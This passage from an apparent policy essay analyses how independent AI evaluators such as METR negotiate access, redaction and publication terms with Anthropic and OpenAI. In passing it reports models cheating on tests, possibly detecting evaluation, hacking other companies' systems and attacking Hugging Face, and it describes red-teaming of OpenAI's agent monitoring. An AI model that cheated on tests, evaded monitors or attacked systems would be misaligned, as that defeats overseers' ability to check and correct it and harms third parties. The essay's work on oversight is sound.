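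Larger studies suggest that pressure can make companies more open to outsiders. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015), Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted repeatedly tended to adopt measures such as public reports on social responsibility and board committees to oversee it. The companies probably meant these measures as a defence, but they also helped independent monitors, and companies that had them became more receptive to later challenges. The researchers couldn't assign activists to companies at random, so some of the targets might already have been becoming more open.

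#### Radical flank effects

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's more extreme members on its moderates a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who studied donations to American civil-rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s, found that moderate groups received more money from outside the movement as radical groups became prominent. The effect can also be negative if the radicals discredit the whole movement.

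In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for a flank effect in the American climate debate. McKibben, a writer and activist, had helped start a campaign urging universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Schifeling and Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and found that as this demand spread, less radical ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. They measured what newspapers discussed and did not measure whether companies changed their behaviour.

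*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. To isolate the cause, the researchers kept the moderate group identical in every condition and varied whether another group in the same movement was radical. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed less radical by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

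Field evidence from Britain suggests the same thing. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. The study had no comparison population that the protests hadn't reached.

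Radical tactics can still hurt the groups that use them. In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. Both results could be true, with moderates gaining support while the protesters lose it.

These experiments give only weak support to a division of labour among AI monitors. They measured public sympathy, whereas a monitor wants answers from a company. Moderates benefited when radicals used tactics such as property damage, which no reputable monitor would use. They did not benefit when a group pursued a radical agenda by ordinary means, which is closer to publishing low grades or calling for a ban on superintelligence. If harsh critics help evaluators get access, this is more likely because a company under attack needs someone credible to vouch for it.

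#### One body or two

If separate organisations handle criticism and cooperation, the critics have no access to lose, and the partner organisation can build the technical knowledge and personal trust that detailed work requires.

Confidentiality usually stops a monitor that partners with a company from passing evidence to outside critics. The company can also answer those critics by pointing to the partnership, which is more convincing if the partner never criticizes it publicly. Some faults are visible only from inside, so they will stay unpublished unless the partner publishes them.

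METR has evaluated models both with and without the developer's involvement, but mostly from different companies. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists up to September 2026, it did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could download and test without anyone's permission. METR also had less of a relationship with these companies to lose. The list is therefore little evidence of whether an evaluator can test a company's models uninvited and then work inside that company soon after.

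It is probably better for some organisations to work with AI companies as partners and for others to criticise the companies publicly. The critics should stay independent of the partners, and the partners should still publish unfavourable findings under their own names rather than leave harsh criticism to the critics.

### Does criticism cost access?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of the common assumption that an evaluator who criticises a company will lose its cooperation. In each review, METR judged both whether the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed and whether the evidence supported that claim. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. The table's verdict for the fourth is based on thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which summarised METR as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming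 that the risk was low.

| Published | Subject | METR on the risk | METR on Anthropic's case | Anthropic's power over the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Mostly adequate | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several subclaims weak | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one point |
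| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Did not adequately support its conclusion | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Methodology questionable | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by the models of 15 July | Low | Models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold | Could redact |

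"Sabotage" here means actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. "Automated research" refers to the danger that models could do scientific research, including AI research, without people.

#### Early reviews

The 2025 review began as a voluntary exercise. Anthropic described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. METR received the unredacted report, an internal review of it and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR also got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen those answers, to check whether Anthropic had misrepresented anything, but it managed to interview only one.

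An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The main remaining disagreement was over the possibility that the model had learned to pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought. METR thought this unlikely in a model of such limited ability and agreed that the risk was low.

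By March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. METR found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tests, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had used different methods to detect cheating. It worried that the model could tell when Anthropic was testing it, and that a small staff survey wouldn't reliably reveal dangerous new abilities. METR would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

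Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues in response. METR published its reviews of both versions. With both reviews and a list of the differences, readers can judge whether the number of issues fell because the company fixed its report or because the evaluator gave in.

#### The May 2026 verdict

The third review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that concluded there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model and were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

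METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer on the employee survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, which might have nudged them towards lower answers.

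Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In private correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected to the reasoning behind the survey, arguing that the danger could exist without full automation. AI that does all the engineering, experiments and analysis could speed up progress enormously, even if people still choose the direction of research.

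METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research after months of public use.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. The original covered the report as it stood, and the updated version left out two issues that METR assumed Anthropic would correct. The significant issue was the miscounted answer, and the minor one was that Anthropic's report had left out "modest" when describing the improved tools, which slightly overstated what the survey showed. METR's main verdict was the same in both versions.

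The corrections made Anthropic's report more accurate without making its case much stronger. They also changed one of METR's ratings. In its original assessment, METR found a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. The summary of the updated assessment reports no such problems and leaves the details to an appendix. METR recommends that readers use the original, which is the right advice because the update alone gives a more favorable picture of what Anthropic first published.

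#### What access followed

METR kept its access. In August it began assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with far more internal data than it had for the earlier reviews. In May it had recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on AI research, and the data METR saw in the autumn included both. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

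On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Reuters reports that the access covers six people, who get company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them under the older terms, so the veto still applied to that 20 October review. They based the fairly lightweight review only on the company's internal risk report.

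METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on the much richer data from the acceleration assessment. METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was more consequential than the one in May because it concerned whether a warning should have been triggered. METR had more access this time, which at least shows that access hadn't stopped it from disagreeing.

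#### Why one willing company proves little

The sequence shows that a monitor can criticize a company without losing access, but not that METR gained access because of its criticism. Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the acceleration assessment grew out of a process that started "earlier in the year", so Anthropic may have agreed to it before the May verdict. All four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* pilot had also given it access by March.

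By October, Anthropic had many other reasons to be generous. Its models had hacked into other companies' systems, Amodei had publicly promised embedded evaluators, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Public pressure might have helped METR's negotiators, as supporters of a division of labour would predict, but the talks may already have been moving in their favour.

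Anthropic is also an unusual company to test. It commissioned the reviews, chose METR and presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, so punishing its reviewer would have been embarrassing. A company that reacts badly to criticism probably would not ask for a review, and an evaluator dropped by such a company might not say so, which means the cases that become public are likely to be the friendly ones.

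METR's criticism never threatened a product, either. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, and in its first three reviews it raised no issue that it considered severe enough to overturn Anthropic's main conclusion. A harder test would be a finding of high risk just before a profitable launch. Anthropic either held a veto over four of the reviews or at least checked them before publication. It blocked nothing, but nobody can tell how much the possibility of being blocked affected what METR wrote.

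OpenAI is a second, weaker example. In August 2026, METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and in September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI evidently kept working with METR, though it may have agreed to the exercise earlier.

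Evaluators would provide better evidence if they published every request for access, every refusal and every case where a company stopped inviting them. With such records for several companies, researchers could compare the access evaluators got after harsh reviews with the access they got after mild ones.

### Objections to doing both

**Cooperation gives companies credit they haven't earned.** People tend to remember that an outsider checked a company and forget what the outsider found. In Anthropic's October announcement, the sentence that mentions METR's reviews of the company's risk reports doesn't include what METR concluded.

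A monitor that partners with a company can reduce this problem by stating its verdict in the first paragraph of its report, listing what it did not examine, and agreeing in advance how the company may use its name, but it can't control what a busy customer or politician concludes from a headline. If a company offers so little access that any finding would be nearly worthless, the monitor should refuse the partnership, because the company would benefit far more than the public.

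**Threats make people less candid.** Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach tested a similar effect in *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003). One player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to return. Some senders could threaten to fine recipients who returned too little. Recipients returned the least when the sender threatened the fine, and the most when the sender could have threatened it but chose not to. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to have strong sanctions but begin with persuasion, though the players were students dividing small sums, and a company with lawyers may respond differently.

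In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and others. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI monitor could similarly promise to credit companies for any flaws they disclose and fix, and to report concealment as a separate, more serious failing.

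METR's experience suggests that a company can stay candid with a monitor that publishes criticism of it. During the March review, Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments, on a model's ability to complete hidden tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. METR published this and added that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems. Anthropic still answered METR's questions in the next review, including the one that revealed the miscounted survey response.

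Critics mostly can't punish companies. A regulator can take away a licence, but most monitors can only embarrass a company, and one whose products sell well may hardly notice. In the game above, if mutual hostility is worth 2.5 to the company instead of 1, the company gains by cheating unless it gives the next round a weight of at least 0.8, even if the monitor catches it immediately.

Monitors can sometimes rely on someone with power over the company, such as OpenAI in the case of the Kumma teddy bear, California's attorney general under SB 53, or investors when the company is about to sell shares. But any of these allies can decide not to act, and a company that has noticed this will take the monitor's threat less seriously. A monitor without such an ally should therefore rely less on deterrence and ask for evidence it can check without trusting the company.

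## Negotiating access and the right to publish

Evidence that a monitor can check for itself is usually in the company's records, and most companies want a signed agreement before they share them. The agreement covers what the monitor may see and what it may publish. Companies have been more willing to compromise on access than on publication, because every extra document they show a monitor could end up in a report.

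### From the 2023 pilots to the summer of 2026

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described the tests as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" rather than audits, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that the evaluators could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities until they had tested the final version and fine-tuned it themselves.

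Practical problems, as well as secrecy, stood in the way of access. Anthropic said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone involved explained that Anthropic was overhauling its deployment system at the time, which made it hard to keep a model running for outsiders with proper access controls. Both organisations also kept changing their points of contact. The commenter proposed that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it.

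The main complaint in 2025 was that testers had too little time. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to the newspaper, testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Later that year, Apollo and AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

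Access to OpenAI's models improved, but the company kept control over publication. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required "review and approval" of the post. This requirement gave OpenAI editorial control, whether or not it changed anything.

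The terms were gentler for METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. According to a reader's comment beneath the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time. The comment also describes METR as setting a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and holding back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR still stood by its conclusions.

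The terms were stricter that summer, when METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their two researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

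### The October negotiations

As recently as 5 October, after the pledges of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A company can therefore have a genuine commercial reason to remove the evidence that readers need.

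Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Those terms are better than the ones METR worked under at OpenAI that year. The company approved the GPT-5.6 Sol post in June and kept METR from independently disclosing redactions in the summer pilot.

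In September the evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR published its principles for working with AI companies. It proposed that companies allow private staff interviews, timely publication of assessments and openness about redactions and limits on access. Companies could agree to this and still keep some information secret, since METR accepted that there would be redactions and wanted readers to know about them.

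Common demands are useful because companies choose their evaluators. If one evaluator turns down poor terms, a company can offer the same terms to another, so a shared minimum works only if its signatories are prepared to refuse contracts that fall below it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

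The law gives monitors a little help. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points to the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. From 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Monitors can already cite the European wording in negotiations, though there is much room to dispute what "adequate" means.

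### Anthropic's three tiers

The talks with Anthropic had already begun to shift by 8 October, and a week later the company announced three tiers of access. Reuters gives the terms:

- Tier one covers narrow investigations, and the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
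- Tier two gives the evaluator more information and lets it publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
- Tier three adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

METR's six people can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share this information when there is a strong enough reason and the request has internal approval.

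Tiers let a company get to know a new evaluator before trusting it, which is reasonable for access to secrets but much less so for publication. A new evaluator can misread a model, but a right of reply would address that, and requiring approval gives the company far more control. Tier one also gives evaluators a reason to be gentle, because Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio may well ignore this incentive, but readers of a mild report cannot tell whether it did.

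Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners get their access from the law, so a bank can't negotiate it away or decline to renew it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, all covering alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Thezvi quotes the terms from OpenAI and Apollo.

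A team of six from Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers), that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, as well as results of training runs with the available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models.

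METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so its role is closer to that of a specialist contractor than a monitor.

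The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones.

| Agreement | What the monitor could see | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | Unreleased models | No right to disclose findings |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Four companies' internal models and some non-public evidence | Its report, with the non-public evidence each company approved |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions it couldn't independently disclose |
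| Anthropic tier one | Material for a narrow investigation | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic tier two | More internal information | Its findings, after redactions it can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic tier three | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Much the same as tier two |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed models, records and staff | Its conclusions, after redactions, with limits on what staff told it |
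| OpenAI and METR | Versions, logs and monitoring records from one training run | Its findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Its findings, after redactions, but no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals | What it learns, after redactions |

Transluce's limit is serious. OpenAI may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and during that time the public will learn nothing from Transluce about how well OpenAI tested it.

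### The attestation rule

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off part of its monitoring for two weeks. Apollo can check the monitoring records for the gap and report it if it is there. If the records are inconclusive, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain that it therefore can't rule out an attempt at subversion in those two weeks.

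OpenAI has a fair reason to want such a rule. An engineer may be wrong, out of date or guessing, and METR's polls at Anthropic showed that staff impressions can differ greatly from better evidence. An attestation also commits the company, so OpenAI can't blame a confused employee if the statement later turns out to be false.

The rule's value depends on how much Apollo can reveal about a refusal. Readers learn something useful from "OpenAI declined to attest to whether monitoring ran continuously in September" and almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation." The rule may also expose sources. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and if only three of them know about the monitoring system, OpenAI can tell roughly who talked when Apollo requests an attestation about it. A monitor whose contract includes this rule should look for records first, send requests for attestation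 in batches, and set a deadline after which it treats silence as a refusal.

### Do the pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

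Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing only works with "employee-level access as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, thought the METR assessment was extremely narrow but the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

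The two sides seem to have different jobs in mind for outside assessors. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An assessor testing four claims needs the records relevant to those claims and has little use for Slack messages. Amodei's proposal included checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which, as thezvi points out, none of the four pilots does. An evaluator checking that can't know in advance which messages or employees will be relevant.

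The pilots fall short of the pledge, but it is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned it, because Altman set no date. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect model release decisions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is also meant to be broader than the first, but it will go ahead only if the two sides agree on its scope. If the agreements for these assessments still don't cover OpenAI's compliance with its own commitments, Korbak's reading will be hard to dispute.

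### The clauses

#### Scope

Companies fear an investigation without limits, which would tie up their staff and could turn up embarrassing material on any subject, but a monitor needs to be able to follow unexpected leads. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this conflict by letting METR set its own priorities within the selected training run. However, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

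A fixed list of claims, such as Apollo's, makes it easy to see whether the monitor completed the assessment. It also lets the company keep its weakest areas off the list. The monitor should reserve the right to ask for a wider scope when it finds something serious, and to publish the request if the company refuses. Apollo's reports will at least list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

#### Systems and records

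Companies worry most that information useful to a rival will get out, whether through theft or careless talk. The worry about theft is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believed that the attackers got no sensitive information.

The monitor needs complete records, including the ones that look bad. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may withhold data that is technically infeasible to provide, that poses a security risk or that it needs to protect as intellectual property, but may not withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but the monitor can't check the reason for withholding data it has never seen. Requiring the company to list each item it withheld, with the reason, would help.

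Monitors also need to keep their held-out test questions private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. A company that could read the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little. This is a risk whenever the monitor works on the company's devices, so the agreement should forbid company staff from reading or storing the monitor's tests.

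#### Staff interviews

The company may fear that an employee will reveal a secret or give a personal opinion that the monitor reports as fact. The monitor needs employees to feel safe describing problems that nobody wrote down. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR. Apollo can suggest OpenAI employees to interview, but OpenAI has to approve them. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That requirement will put off the people a monitor most wants to hear from, because an employee who approaches an outsider about a problem has often already failed to get managers to deal with it. Having company staff observe embedded teams at work, a measure the companies discussed in October, could also put these employees off. METR has asked for interviews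 to be private, which would keep observers out of them.

#### Time

A company wants to launch on schedule and doesn't want to support outsiders for months. The monitor needs enough time with the complete evidence, which may not be available until long after the monitor arrives. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was supposed to take two days but took six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The agreement should count the monitor's time from the day the company delivers the agreed records.

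It should also reserve time to test the final version. AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that those safeguards blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood likewise had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. A few days for retesting would have been a small addition to either exercise.

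#### Comment period

Companies fear that a report will contain errors or surprise them on publication day, and monitors fear that inviting comments will lead to delay or negotiation. METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025 and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, published its evaluation on 7 August. Six days is tight but workable for a short report. Two or three weeks would be fairer for a longer one, after which the monitor would publish even if the company hadn't answered.

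A company's comments can also affect a report without changing its facts. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They were unusually honest about this, but readers would learn more from a log of the changes, like the one recommended above for monitors that work without permission.

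#### Redaction right

The company wants to keep trade secrets, private data and dangerous technical details out of the report. The monitor needs to keep its conclusions in, with enough evidence to support them. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can use such a clause to block publication of almost any interesting finding.

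Anthropic's October terms for METR are better than Apollo's terms with OpenAI because they limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance. Those categories include the three kinds of information that METR's team can't see, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but they let OpenAI remove the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in METR's acceleration assessment show how much evidence a report can lose while its conclusions stay intact. A narrow list of categories protects the monitor better than a rule about motives, because an outsider can check whether a passage concerns customer data but not why someone wanted it removed.

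#### Freedom to describe redactions

A company may worry that describing a redaction will reveal the secret or make the company look as though it is hiding something, but the monitor needs readers to know what is missing and whether it matters. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR described the redactions without revealing anything confidential. He said METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions.

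In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) went further and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which it could do because Anthropic had shown it the unredacted version. METR's October agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI both preserve this kind of freedom, which METR and Redwood did not have in the summer.

#### Limits on working for rivals

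The field is small, so the best evaluators will often be in demand at several companies at once. Each company fears that an evaluator will reveal its confidential information to another, even by accident. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one.

That ban is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have stopped METR from working at OpenAI while its team was at Anthropic, and would leave nobody able to notice that two companies share a fault. METR can instead restrict which of its researchers see a company's information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the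 company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

#### Ending the agreement

The company wants to be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or breaks security rules, but the monitor needs to know that the company can't end the agreement to stop an unwelcome report. Companies in the Frontier Risk Report could apparently withdraw without public disclosure. This is the worst arrangement for readers, who would never learn if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its private report.

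The agreement should require written notice, with a reason, before either side ends it, except that access may be suspended immediately after a security breach. After the agreement ends, the monitor should keep the right to publish what it has already found, under the same redaction rules, and to announce that it has left. Without terms like these, the protection from retaliation in the evaluators' letter would be worth little.

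### Which losses do the most damage

A monitor rarely gets every clause it wants, so it has to know which ones to prioritize. This ranking starts with the clauses whose loss is most likely to mislead readers about the company.

1. **Limits on redaction.** Without them, the company can effectively veto the report. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If a company hires four such evaluators independently and can block any report it dislikes, the chance that it gets at least one clean report to publish is $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%.
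2. **Freedom to describe redactions.** If the monitor can reveal what is missing, readers can discount the finding accordingly. If it can't, they will treat a gutted report as a complete one.
3. **Ending the agreement.** A company that can't veto a report may still end the work before the report exists. This clause would rank lower if the monitor could always publish what it had found so far.
4. **Systems and records.** Missing records can make a conclusion wrong without the monitor noticing, as the incomplete transcripts from OpenAI nearly did.
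5. **Scope.** A narrow finding can still be true, and readers can allow for its limits if the monitor states them prominently. The danger is that the company advertises it as a general verdict.
6. **Time.** A rushed test misses things, but the monitor usually knows that it was rushed and can say so.
7. **Staff interviews.** Good records can replace many interviews. They can't replace a warning from an employee about something the monitor would never have looked for.
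8. **Comment period.** If it is too short, errors get through, though the monitor can correct them later. If it is too long, the finding is out of date when it appears.
9. **Limits on working for rivals.** These restrict what else the monitor can do and make comparisons between companies harder, but they hardly affect the finding in hand.

The order in the middle of the list depends on what the monitor is trying to find out. If it is checking whether a company follows its own safety rules, staff interviews belong above time and perhaps above scope, because employees know which rules people ignore. The top two should stay first for almost any question. A monitor that can't get either of them would do better to decline the agreement and work from public evidence, because it can then at least tell readers everything it knows.

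## Deciding who pays and who appoints the monitor

Good contract clauses are of little use if the company chose a monitor it expected to be lenient. A stricter monitor may also soften its report if it needs the company to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) what an auditor worries about after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" The strongest evidence on what happens when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial on polluting factories in India.

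### The Gujarat trial

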